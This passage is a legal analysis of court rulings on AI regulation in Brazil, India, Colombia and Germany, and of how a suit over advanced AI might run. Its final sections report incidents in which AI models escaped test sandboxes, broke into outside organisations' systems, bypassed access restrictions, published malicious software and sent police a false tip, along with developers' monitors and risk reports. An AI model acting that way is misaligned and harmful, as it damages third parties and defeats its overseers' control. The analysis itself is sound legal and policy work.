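Barroso was the rapporteur, the justice who prepares the case and votes first. In an online voting session in September 2025, he voted to declare the omission without setting a deadline, and Justice Alexandre de Moraes agreed. Dino then had the case moved to a debate in court because he considered it very important.

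In his written vote in *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 73*, Barroso gave two reasons for caution. Judges may lack the knowledge to settle complex technical questions, and their rulings may have wider effects that nobody can foresee. In the debate, he added that technology changes quickly, saying that the fixed telephone took 75 years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. He had removed a deadline from his original draft for this reason.

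These are good reasons for letting Congress decide what the law should contain, and for Barroso's other decision, not to write an interim rule. But they do little to justify refusing a deadline, which leaves the content to Congress anyway. The main problem with waiting, as Justice Cristiano Zanin saw, is that technology keeps changing, so without a law workers would always be waiting for protection.

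Justice Gilmar Mendes answered the worry about speed differently. He expected any law on this subject to be provisional. He said Congress can give a law an expiry date and then decide whether to renew it, while courts usually mean their decisions to be more final. This seems the best argument in the debate for making Congress act before the technology settles, and it also counts against a detailed rule written by the court.

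Dino, a former member of Congress, said that the legislature suffered from a "deliberative crisis" and that a deadline would help its debates. He proposed 18 months, the STF's usual period. Barroso said he preferred to leave the date open but would not object. In his written vote, Dino asked instead for 24 months, which the STF adopted. In its order, the court ruled "in the terms of the rapporteur's vote", although Barroso, the rapporteur, still declined to set any deadline in his written vote. The mismatch probably has no legal effect, because the order expressly sets the 24-month deadline.

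The order sets no consequence if Congress misses the 24-month deadline. In the paternity leave case, the STF had reserved the power to make the rule itself if Congress failed to act, but it did not do so here, and it did not give the task to another public body. Congress had missed earlier deadlines of this kind, so this one may put little pressure on it.

### Barroso's remark about an AI moratorium

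Justice Edson Fachin, who presided, asked Barroso whether he wanted at least to appeal to Congress to pass the law. Barroso answered that every finding of an omission contains such an appeal. He then recalled that a thousand leading AI scientists had asked companies and governments for a moratorium on AI research. "Do you know what happened, Minister Flávio Dino?" he asked. "Nothing. Nobody stopped." He said it would be naive to think that anyone could limit technological progress, because there is a technological race in AI.

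He was probably thinking of an open letter of March 2023, which proposed something much narrower than a moratorium on research. It asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused.

Barroso's conclusion does not follow from the example. The letter was a request with no sanction, and no government turned it into law. Its failure shows that competing companies tend to ignore requests, but it is weak evidence of whether they would obey a statute. It also casts some doubt on Barroso's own proposal to send Congress an appeal with no deadline.

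The clause is about what employers do with AI inside Brazil, and Brazil can regulate that. A Brazilian ban on developing AI might achieve little, because Brazil cannot stop companies in other countries from developing it.

Later in the debate, Barroso said the greatest worry about AI was that it might become conscious, develop a will of its own and take over the world. He cited the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who reports that scientists put the risk at 10% and asks whether anyone would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Barroso said he would not. He then gave the scale of the coming change as a reason for setting no deadline, which is surprising, because most people who took such a risk seriously would want legislators to hurry. His remarks did not affect the order, because the clause protects workers and nobody had asked the STF to address a loss of control over AI.

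### How far Congress may restrict automation

The most important limit in the reasoning is a single sentence: protection from automation "cannot mean limitations on technological progress". The Supremo Tribunal Federal repeats it in the official summary at the head of the judgment. Barroso derives it in three steps:

1. The constitution tries to reconcile free enterprise with the value of human work.
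2. It also tells the state to encourage technological development.
3. Protection from automation therefore cannot limit technological progress.

The third step goes further than the first two justify. When a constitution sets two goals, legislators can normally give up a little of one to protect the other. A duty to encourage technology in general does not forbid every rule that slows some use of it.

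Barroso does not seem to have meant the sentence literally either. In the same vote, he says that employers should not use technologies that injure workers or force them to work at an exhausting pace, which is a limit on technology. The sentence makes more sense as a ban on stopping technological development, which would leave Congress free to regulate how employers introduce new machines.

Other justices supported this narrower reading. Dino wrote that the law should settle when, on what conditions and within what limits employers may automate. Cármen Lúcia said that the law could leave automation open, but not protection. Mendes thought automation needed safeguards but did not want it banned.

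Barroso wanted Congress to provide for training and social safety nets. He said that an Uber driver whose job disappears will not become a programmer, even if the economy creates more jobs than it destroys. He made clear that this advice was obiter dictum, a remark that is not part of the decision, so Congress does not have to choose training. The sentence about technological progress is not in the operative order either, but a company challenging a strict automation law would quote it.

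Dino also raised the problem of funding pensions, which training might not solve. Brazil pays pensions largely out of current workers' contributions. If machines replace many of these workers, contributions will shrink while the number of pensioners grows. Taxes would then have to rise, and Dino noted that Congress had rejected a tax increase on online betting that same week.

He described three bills that show how much choice Congress has:

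| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| PL 1.091/2019, in the Chamber | Employers must negotiate with the union before automating and try to find other work for the people they replace. Companies whose automation causes mass dismissals pay higher social contributions. |
| PL 2.421/2023, in the Chamber | A basic income fund supports workers whom AI has pushed into worse-paid jobs. |
| PL 4.035/2019, in the Senate | Employers give six months' notice of automation, begin with dangerous, unhealthy or strenuous work, and pay dismissed workers at least three months' wages. |

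The bill on a basic income fund would create a safety net, which easily fits Barroso's advice. The other two would make automation slower or more expensive. They would be unconstitutional on a literal reading of his sentence and probably acceptable on the narrower one. Barroso listed negotiation with unions among the protective measures in past bills and did not object to it.

### Old evidence about a new technology

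Barroso's written vote was more than two years old when the STF decided the case. He asked Congress for its response in September 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the vote, he calls ChatGPT's launch "recent" and cites web pages he consulted in May 2023. The main studies he cites date from 2018 and 2020.

One of them, by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that 14% of jobs in its member countries had a risk of automation above 70%, and another 32% had a risk between 50% and 70%. It found that more skilled jobs generally have a lower risk. But Barroso also cites reports that chatbots threaten journalists, translators, accountants and programmers, whose jobs are mostly skilled. The older finding may not apply to generative AI.

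The evidence about Brazil was mixed too. Estimates like the Prosecutor-General's 50% usually measure how much work machines could do, not how many people employers will dismiss. Barroso noted in the debate that Brazil was close to full employment and that mass unemployment might never come. Dino thought the country was about to enter an era of technological unemployment.

Brazil's constitution itself requires the law, so the STF did not have to decide who was right. Evidence this old and divided would have been a serious problem under Germany's duty to protect.

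The ruling is also a limited precedent because it relies on an express clause. Barroso conceded that the clause might look obsolete but held that Congress must obey it until it is repealed. The 1988 Constitution has no such clause about AI that helps people build weapons or escapes its developers' control.

### When the 24 months end

The order doesn't say when Congress's 24 months begin. Counted from the day of the ruling, they end on 9 October 2027, and Congress had used almost 14 of them by early December 2026. The period may end a little later, because the 18 months that the STF set for paternity leave ran out about 19 months after the paternity leave ruling.

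Congress does not appear to have passed the law. Senado Notícias' *Para onde vai a legislação trabalhista?* (2026), published on 13 November, quotes Senator Teresa Leitão listing the use of AI among the subjects Brazil's labour code still has to address. In the same article, the labour sociologist José Pastore, who advises the national confederation of commerce, complains that Brazil has a single labour law with little room to adjust to different industries. The Senate made a similar argument in its defence in the automation case. The difficulty is real, because a rule that suits a car factory may make no sense for a translation agency.

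Since the ruling, Congress has amended the constitution to give employees two days of rest for every five days of work, so it has not been too busy or too divided for labour reform. That amendment offered an immediate benefit to millions of voters. A law on automation would mostly help people who do not yet know that they will lose their jobs, so it has fewer obvious supporters.

If Congress misses the deadline, someone will have to go back to court and ask for an interim rule. Barroso will not take part, because he retired from the STF in October 2025. The justices would have to borrow an existing rule, and none fits well. The closest may be the STF's 2022 ruling that employers must involve the union before a mass dismissal. That ruling already covers some dismissals caused by automation, but it does not protect workers who are dismissed individually.

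An individual worker could also ask for a writ of injunction, but the judge would face a harder version of the same problem. A father can ask for a number of days of leave, while it is much less clear what a dismissed bank clerk should ask for.

### The general AI bill

Congress has a better-known bill on AI, PL 2338/2023. A commission of jurists prepared the draft, and during the debate Barroso mentioned two of its members, the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, ten months before the STF decided the automation case.

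The bill has been in the Chamber since then. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). This was sensible, since any change the Chamber makes has to go back to the Senate.

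By mid-July the Chamber had put the vote off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Meanwhile, companies had to follow strict rules from Brazil's electoral court on AI in campaigns. On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill as still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached. The Chamber does not appear to have voted on it since.

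A new Congress takes office in February 2027. The bill will survive the change, because the Chamber keeps bills that come from the Senate. But the new members may want to reopen it, and they will have only about eight months before the STF's deadline.

### Whether the AI bill would satisfy the order

Congress could plausibly argue that its AI bill would satisfy the order, because the STF set no minimum content for the law and Barroso insisted that Congress should have room to choose its own model. The Senate's version treats AI systems that help employers hire, assess or dismiss people as high-risk, which means stricter duties for the companies that develop and use them. This addresses one of Dino's concerns, that recruitment software may discriminate against minorities. The bill also tells regulators to work with the labour ministry on guidelines for reducing job losses and training workers.

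There are three problems with this argument.

1. **Automation is wider than AI.** Barroso's own examples include machines that harvest crops and robots that build cars. Many of these use no AI, so a law about AI would leave out some of the workers whom the clause protects.
2. **A law that merely touches the subject is not enough.** Congress passed a national policy on digital education in 2023, and Zanin found that it did not fully meet the constitutional command.
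3. **Guidelines are not yet protection.** The constitution requires a law. If the law only tells officials to write guidelines, a worker who loses a job to a machine may have nothing to rely on until they do.

The Senate's version would therefore probably be a partial answer. Ribeiro could fix this fairly easily by adding a chapter that covers all automation and gives workers a definite right, such as retraining or notice. The STF would be unlikely to reject such a law as too modest, given how much discretion Barroso wanted to leave to Congress. But the addition might make the bill harder to pass, because employers who accept the rest of it may oppose new costs for dismissing people.

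The STF is not supervising the order, so nobody will automatically rule on whether Congress has complied. Congress could pass the AI bill, announce that it had complied and wait for someone to sue. Even if the bill becomes law before October 2027, the order may have contributed little. The Senate had already passed the bill when the STF ruled, and the reported reasons for the delay in 2026 were an unfinished report, talks with the Senate and the elections. The addition of a chapter on automation, which the Senate's version lacked, would be much better evidence that the order had an effect.

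## Petitions about AI in India and Colombia

In 2026, India's Supreme Court twice turned away lawyers who had asked it for safeguards on AI. Colombia's Constitutional Court has ordered two sets of AI rules since 2024. The people who brought those cases had asked only for a child's health care and the code of a public health app. None of these rulings orders a legislature to pass a law.

### The Goswami petition

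Narendra Kumar Goswami, an advocate, wrote to the Indian government about AI in February 2026 and also petitioned the Supreme Court. According to The New Indian Express' *SC asks authorities to consider suggestions on framing guidelines on AI ethics* (2026), he wanted:

- an expert committee to write binding guidelines, including human oversight of all high-risk government systems;
- a public impact assessment and an independent bias audit, within six weeks, of AI used in welfare, predictive policing, facial recognition and content moderation;
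- a complete inventory of those systems;
- steps towards an Act of Parliament on how the state develops and uses AI.

The petition was mostly about the government's own AI, so even complete success would have left private developers largely alone.

At the hearing on 13 August, Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justices Joymalya Bagchi and V. Mohana asked Goswami what they could do. He asked only for a sworn statement from the government listing the high-risk systems that its ministries use or plan to use. The judges replied, "We are not the experts," and called the issue highly technical and a matter of policy. They told him to send his petition to the government as a representation (a formal written request) and asked the authorities to consider his suggestions.

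The Supreme Court declined the plea without giving an opinion on its merits, so it did not decide that the constitution allows the government to use AI without the safeguards sought. *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use* (Shrivastava, 2026) treats the decision as a refusal, which it was in practice, but another claimant could raise the question again.

The judges' lack of expertise is a good reason not to write technical guidelines, but a weak one for rejecting the one request Goswami pressed, because officials can list their own systems without technical help from a court. The same court had set nutritional standards in the right-to-food case without expertise in nutrition, although there it had existing programmes to enforce and Goswami could point to none. His request for an Act of Parliament would probably have failed anyway, because the court does not order legislatures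 to legislate.

### A second refusal in November

The next petition targeted private companies. Puneet Bhasin, also an advocate, asked the Supreme Court to recognise "mental sovereignty" as a fundamental right that would protect people's thoughts and decisions from manipulation by social media platforms and AI. Justices Bagchi and Mohana, who had both heard Goswami's case, refused to entertain the petition on 30 November 2026 (Roy, *Supreme Court refuses to entertain plea for safeguards against algorithmic manipulation*).

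Bagchi said that any source of information, whether an AI or a book, affects how a person thinks. That makes it difficult to say where influence becomes manipulation. He also said that working out a policy was beyond the court's domain. The judges said that the 2017 privacy judgment already provided the legal foundations for the proposed new right. This may help a later claimant who challenges one specific practice instead of asking for a general policy.

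In their order, the judges called the issue one of "seminal importance" and said it "would require legislative interventions". They then told the government to examine a representation that Bhasin had sent it on 18 October. The Indian judges treated the need for a law as a reason to end the case. A judge in Brazil or Germany who thought that only a new law could solve a problem might instead ask whether the legislature had breached a duty by not passing one.

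### Deepfakes in the Delhi High Court

An earlier case about AI lasted much longer. In late 2023 the lawyer Chaitanya Rohilla asked the Delhi High Court for rules on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI. The journalist Rajat Sharma filed a similar petition in 2024. The government set up a committee on deepfakes on 20 November 2024, one day before a hearing. The judges then asked the committee to hear from platforms and victims, among others, and to report within about three months.

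India's electronics ministry published draft rules on synthetic content in October 2025 and final rules on 10 February 2026. Platforms must label such content clearly, and the largest ones must ask users to declare it. Services that let people create synthetic content must label it too, so the rules apply directly to some AI companies. Platforms must also remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36. The ministry made these changes by amending its existing rules for online services, without a new Act of Parliament.

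The litigation probably prompted the ministry to set up the committee, given the date, but it is much less clear that the case sped up the rules. The government had already promised regulation in November 2023, after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused an outcry, and the electronics minister spoke of having a draft within weeks. The ministry published the draft almost two years later, eleven months after setting up the committee. The case may have stopped the government from dropping the subject, but there were plenty of other reasons to act.

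The High Court's approach had one advantage over the Supreme Court's in the Goswami case, because the High Court kept the petitions open. Officials who have to report at the next hearing need to have done something by then. Goswami and Bhasin have no such date to rely on.

### India's draft rules for AI in courts

India's Supreme Court has been more willing to regulate AI in the courts themselves, although it prefers to do so administratively. In December 2025 it declined to hear Kartikeya Rawal's petition for guidelines on AI in the judiciary, and the chief justice said the court would deal with the matter administratively.

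Six months later its AI committee published draft regulations, as Bakshi (2026) reported on 3 June in *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*. According to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026), the 35-page draft covers every court in India, as well as tribunals and commissions that decide cases. Staff could use AI to find defects in new filings, prepare lists of cases and schedule hearings. Regulation 20 would forbid using AI to reach judgments, sentence people or decide whether a witness is credible. A human judicial officer would always have to make the final decision.

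The committee accepted public comments until 20 June. In July, the association of lawyers qualified to file cases in the Supreme Court urged caution about using AI in the judicial system (LiveLaw, *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns*, 2026).

The court published detailed draft rules on AI about ten weeks before its judges told Goswami that they were not experts. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because judges know how courts work and had seen cases invented by AI tools influence judgments. But the draft also covers transparency, data protection and human oversight, the safeguards Goswami wanted for the rest of government, so technical difficulty can't fully explain the refusal in August. The judges' authority over their own courts probably matters more.

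### The Colombian judge who used ChatGPT

Colombia's first major ruling on AI began as a dispute over medical fees. A mother, whom the court calls Blanca, asked a health insurer to exempt her autistic son from certain charges and pay for his transport to therapy. She won her case in December 2022. In January 2023 an appeal judge upheld the decision and copied answers from ChatGPT 3.5 into the judgment.

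The Constitutional Court took up the case and asked whether a judge or a machine had decided it, and whether the chatbot might have introduced errors or biases into the reasons. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) upheld the decision because the appeal judge had set out the applicable law, found a matching precedent and solved the case before turning to ChatGPT. He had also kept the boy's personal data out of his questions. But the court found that he had not fully met the standards of transparency and responsibility.

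This test is easy to evade. The order of the paragraphs in a judgment does not prove the order in which the judge thought, because a judge who asked the chatbot first could put its answers at the end.

Three of the six orders concern AI:

1. The court urged all judges to assess carefully whether and how to use such tools, and listed twelve principles for judges and their staff, among them privacy, verification and human control.
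2. It gave the judiciary's governing council four months to publish a guide to generative AI in the courts.
3. It told the council to send the ruling to every court and to keep training judges on the risks and benefits of AI.

The council carried out these orders fairly quickly. In September 2024 it distributed the ruling with the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024). It also produced a plain-language guide, the *ABC de la Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024). It adopted full guidelines on 16 December, four and a half months after the ruling. The deadline was four months from the day the council was notified, so the guidelines were on time or nearly so.

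The judges addressed none of the orders to Congress, although they surveyed national legislative proposals and foreign rules on AI in their reasoning. They could enforce their principles without a statute because courts already control their own proceedings. In 2026 Colombia's Supreme Court punished a lawyer for filing a document with legal material that an AI tool had invented, according to El Cronista's *La Corte Suprema falló en contra de los empleados que utilizan ChatGPT*.

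### The code of CoronApp

The second Colombian case concerned AI and other automated systems used by the executive. In August 2020 Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía asked the National Digital Agency for the source code of CoronApp, the government's Covid-19 app, which people had downloaded about 13.5 million times by that December. The agency refused, saying that publishing the code could put users' personal data at risk, that the app was still changing and that the code was under copyright. Upegui filed a tutela and lost in two courts.

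He won in the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025), largely because the agency had the burden of proof. Under Colombia's transparency law of 2014, a public body that withholds information must show that releasing it would cause present, probable and specific harm that outweighs the public's interest in the information. The agency had described only general risks. The judges found that the code did not contain the users' data, which should be in separate, protected databases. Criminals could also build a fake copy of the app without access to the code. The agency had told the court that there were ways to publish the code and keep the data safe.

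The lower courts had ruled against Upegui partly because they found the technical risks unclear. The Constitutional Court criticised them for this because the law requires judges to resolve doubts in favour of openness. A difficult technical question therefore helped the claimant, whereas in India it helped the government. India also has an access-to-information law, passed in 2005, that requires officials to justify a refusal. If Goswami had asked for details of one named system and officials had refused, he could have brought the judges a much narrower question.

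The court gave the health ministry, which by then owned the app, 15 days to hand over the code and its full history, after taking any security measures needed to protect personal data. But Upegui had waited four and a half years, and the app was no longer in use.

The judges then went further than he had asked. They said that algorithmic transparency, meaning access to enough information to understand and assess an automated system, needed specific regulation. They gave the National Digital Agency, the Inspector General and the ombudsman, rather than Congress, six months to set minimum standards for automated decision systems used by the state.

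The ruling led the Procuraduría General de la Nación and Defensoría del Pueblo to issue *Directiva Conjunta No. 007* (2025) on 30 September 2025, about seven months later. It applies to all public bodies and to private organisations that perform public functions, and sets out when they must assess a system's impact before introducing it. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that these bodies must publish information about their systems and answer requests for source code with either the code or an explanation. Their contractors must also follow the directive. A company that sells AI to a ministry may therefore have to meet the standards, but one that sells only to the public does not.

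Some bodies have complied. Banco de la República, the central bank, publishes a list of its algorithmic systems. The Agencia de Renovación del Territorio, a rural development agency, states in its *Algorithmic Transparency Declaration* that it uses none. Public bodies have a good deal to disclose. Castellanos Sánchez (2025) counts 125 chatbots in the public sector in *Caracterización de 125 Chatbots en el Sector Público Colombiano*. Two examples cannot show how complete the disclosures are, but Colombia's court did obtain much the same kind of inventory that Goswami failed to get from India's court.

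### Where Colombia's AI bills stand

Without an order from the court, Congress has continued at its own pace. The science minister introduced a general AI bill on 28 July 2025 (Florez Porras and Montaño Arizala, 2025, *Informe de ponencia para primer debate del Proyecto de Ley No. 043*). *ABC del Proyecto de Ley* (Minciencias, 2025), the science ministry's summary, describes a law based on managing risks, protecting rights and promoting innovation.

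The government asked Congress on 8 September to treat the bill as urgent, according to the Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley número 43* (2025). The constitution gives each chamber 30 days to decide on an urgent bill. More than six months later, on 26 March 2026, a coalition of interested groups, the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor sobre Regulación de Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia, was still writing to the committees responsible for the bill (*Intervención ciudadana colectiva*, 2026). Guevara Villabón and Quintero Cardona's *Informe de ponencia para primer debate del Proyecto de Ley No. 042* (2025) endorsed a rival bill, which Congress later shelved.

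Colombia's new Congress took office on 20 July 2026. Universidad Externado's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC No. 16* (2026) lists AI among the subjects of the technology bills introduced in Congress's first weeks. One of them, from the right-wing party Centro Democrático, concerns AI at work (*Armonización de la inteligencia artificial para el trabajo*, 2026). Another would promote AI in government procedures (Gaceta del Congreso, *Proyecto de Ley número 102 de 2026 Cámara*, 2026). Colombia does not appear to have passed a general AI law since the new Congress took office.

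Colombia's Congress can legislate on AI when the subject is narrow. In July 2025, without a court order to do so, it increased the penalty for using AI to impersonate someone.

### Whether judges regulate the state more readily than companies

The two Colombian cases suggest that judges will order AI rules for courts and officials but leave the regulation of private developers to the legislature. The German ruling on police data analysis also fits this pattern, but the other cases fit it less well.

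| Case | Whose conduct | What the judges did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT ruling, Colombia | Judges | Ordered guidelines within four months |
| CoronApp, Colombia | Public bodies | Ordered disclosure, and standards within six months |
| Police data analysis, Germany | Police | Voided one law and restricted the use of another |
| Goswami, India | Mostly public bodies | Asked the government to consider his suggestions |
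| Bhasin, India | Private platforms and AI | Told the government to examine a representation |
| Deepfakes, India | Mostly private platforms and users | Asked a government committee to report |
| Automation, Brazil | Employers | Gave Congress 24 months to pass a law |
| Online platforms, Brazil | Private platforms | Wrote interim rules |

India's Supreme Court did not order rules for AI, whether the government's or private companies'. Brazil's STF, by contrast, ordered a law that would bind private employers and wrote rules for private platforms itself. Neither Brazilian ruling regulates how companies build AI models, but they show that judges do not always leave the regulation of private companies to the legislature.

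Courts have also ruled against AI developers directly. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics, in a suit brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. The court applied an existing statute to one defendant and required nothing of parliament. Its decision can still affect how other developers train their models, since they could face similar claims.

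A better explanation may be that judges act when they have a specific legal text to apply. Upegui had the transparency law, GEMA had copyright law, and Brazil's Prosecutor-General had a constitutional clause on automation. Goswami and Bhasin relied on broad rights and asked for a whole policy. Such texts bind the state more often than they bind companies, because constitutional rights and transparency laws mainly apply to public bodies. Judges would therefore appear to prefer regulating the state even if they had no such preference.

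The cases also differ in how they reached the judges. Colombia's Constitutional Court chooses which tutela rulings to review, so it could pick cases that raised a question about AI it wanted to answer. The Indian judges had to respond to the petitions Goswami and Bhasin brought.

No court in the four countries appears to have ordered a legislature to pass a law on the developers of advanced AI by early December 2026, but claimants have hardly asked for one. Goswami wanted a law on the state's use of AI, Bhasin wanted protection from manipulation, and the Colombian claimants did not ask for legislation.

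## How a case over advanced AI would run

Suppose someone goes to court in each of the four countries and argues that the state has failed to protect life and security against severe harm from the most capable AI models. Brazil's courts would be the most likely to order the legislature to pass a law, although the constitutional text does not fit the claim well. The German claim would probably fail because the European Union already has a law on these models. In Colombia and India, a claimant might win orders against officials, but almost certainly none against the legislature.

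### Choosing the claimant

In Brazil, any party with a seat in Congress could file a direct action for omission without naming a victim.

German complainants must show that the legislature's failure to act affects their own rights. A danger that threatens everybody can still meet this test, because the Federal Constitutional Court admitted individuals' complaints about global warming. It rejected complaints from two environmental associations, so an AI safety group should not sue in its own name. A better complainant would be a dialysis patient who depends on a hospital that a cyberattack could shut down.

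Indian judges turned Goswami and Bhasin away partly because both asked them for a whole policy. A company suing because an AI agent had broken into its computers would give the judges specific facts to decide.

In Colombia the tutela requires a threat to the claimant's own fundamental rights. The young people in the Amazon case met that condition even though the danger they cited was mostly decades away. Anyone may also bring a popular action, a separate procedure for collective rights. A 1998 statute lists the prevention of technically foreseeable disasters among those rights, which fits a claim over advanced AI well. But judges use the popular action to direct officials and companies, so it would not produce a statute.

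### Finding the duty

Brazil's constitutional clause on automation protects only workers. The closest text for advanced AI is article 225, on the environment, which requires the state to control techniques, methods and substances that pose a risk to life. An AI model is arguably such a technique. The claimant could also cite the STF's 2025 ruling on online platforms, in which the justices found a partial omission because the existing law gave fundamental rights too little protection, even though no clause expressly called for a new law.

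A case in Brazil would be most likely to fail at this point, because Congress would have two good answers. First, Article 225 is about the environment, and its clause on risky techniques does not contain the words "as established by law", so officials might be able to control these techniques without a new statute. Second, Congress would quote the automation judgment, in which the Supremo Tribunal Federal said it was impossible to stop technological development.

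German law already requires the state to protect life before any harm has occurred, so the dispute there would be about whether the state has breached that duty.

In India, the right to life would cover the danger, but a request for an Act of Parliament would fail under *Ashwani Kumar*. The strongest petition would instead ask the judges to make the government decide whether an existing rule on reporting cyber incidents should cover break-ins by AI agents. Under that rule, the national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required companies to report many cyber incidents within six hours since 2022. India's information technology statute already lets CERT-In give binding directions, so Parliament would not have to pass anything.

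Under Colombia's constitution, the authorities exist to protect people's lives, among other things. But a complaint that no law covers advanced AI alleges an absolute omission, and the Constitutional Court would refuse to hear it. Congress increased the penalty for impersonating people with AI in 2025, and a claimant could challenge that law as incomplete. That challenge would probably fail too, because a law on impersonation has no obvious reason to cover dangerous models.

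### What the evidence proves

The German climate complainants relied on a scientific panel that the government also accepted. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews research published before December 2025. Brazil, Germany and India nominated experts to its advisory panel, but Colombia is not among the countries it names. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that the world's frameworks for managing AI risks are "still immature". An Indian petitioner could quote this to show that the government knows about the problem.

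The AI review, however, carries less weight than the climate panel's work, whose summaries governments approve line by line. The AI review has a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments supporting it, so a state could dispute its findings without contradicting itself.

The findings also vary in strength. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on cybersecurity robust. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in attacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons, but nobody knows how far practical obstacles would still stop an attacker. Bengio and colleagues write that current systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside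 anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Any government defending the case would quote that finding, and the claimant would reply that it describes models from 2025.

Newer evidence comes from the developers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The US company Anthropic then checked 141,006 test runs of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the models got into the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. The two organisations that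 Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which the search had missed and staff discovered only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

In October the company published more cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around access restrictions and technical limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that one model sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam, and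 nobody acted on it.

A court would probably believe these reports, because a company has little reason to invent its own failures. They prove that AI agents can break into outsiders' computers without anyone intending it, and that the victims may not notice. They do not prove severe harm, and Anthropic says the October cases had minimal real-world impact. It also says it saw no evidence in the three July cases of a model "pursuing a goal of its own", and it blames those break-ins mainly on the faulty test environment. A claimant could answer that one of the models identified the target as real in all four of its runs and continued the attack each time.

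The larger problem is that the developers control the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They state that they worked solely from that report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. Still, a judge could not treat such a review as an independent check of the facts. Outsiders could test the main safety argument in the collider case by looking at the stars, but testing an AI developer's safety argument would require the company's records.

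An earlier document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), might help a claimant more than the incidents do. It puts the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The German court has said that apocalyptic harm from a research project is acceptable only if it is practically impossible, and the reported risk does not obviously meet that standard. But the standard may not apply, because the court was discussing a project in which the German state took part, and a catastrophe need not be apocalyptic.

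Given this evidence, the claimant should probably argue that the state has failed to find out how dangerous the models are. The claimant would then have to prove that a disaster is a serious possibility and that officials do not know how great the risk is. Both are much easier to prove than that a disaster is likely.

### Whether the state has done too little

Brazil, Colombia and India have no general law on advanced AI, but their governments would deny that they had failed to act and could point to their laws against hacking. Those laws usually punish people who break into computer systems on purpose, so they may not cover a developer whose test causes a break-in by accident.

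They could also cite what the developers do voluntarily. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access in all its internal tests after the October findings. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that both companies were slowing some releases or pausing some training, but neither was stopping. These steps reduce the danger, so a court should take them into account. But they are weak evidence that the state has met its own duty, since a company can reverse them at any time.

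In Brazil, Congress would also argue that it needs more time. Most of the omissions the STF has condemned had lasted more than ten years, and hardly anyone thought a law on general-purpose AI was urgent before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The general AI bill now in the Chamber of Deputies contains some duties for developers of general-purpose models. If Congress passes it, the claimant would have to show that the law is inadequate.

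India's government has a different defence, because it has considered the question and decided against a law for now. It concluded in its AI guidelines of November 2025 that existing statutes were enough. The Supreme Court would almost certainly treat that as a policy choice.

### How the EU AI Act changes the German claim

The EU's AI Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to evaluate the dangers, take steps to limit them and report serious incidents. It applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A German complainant therefore cannot say that no law exists and would have to show that the protection falls significantly short.

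The most plausible gap concerns testing. The Act exempts research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers the summer's incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that other people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover the stage at which the known break-ins happened. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, and a German court that referred it would usually wait more than a year for an answer.

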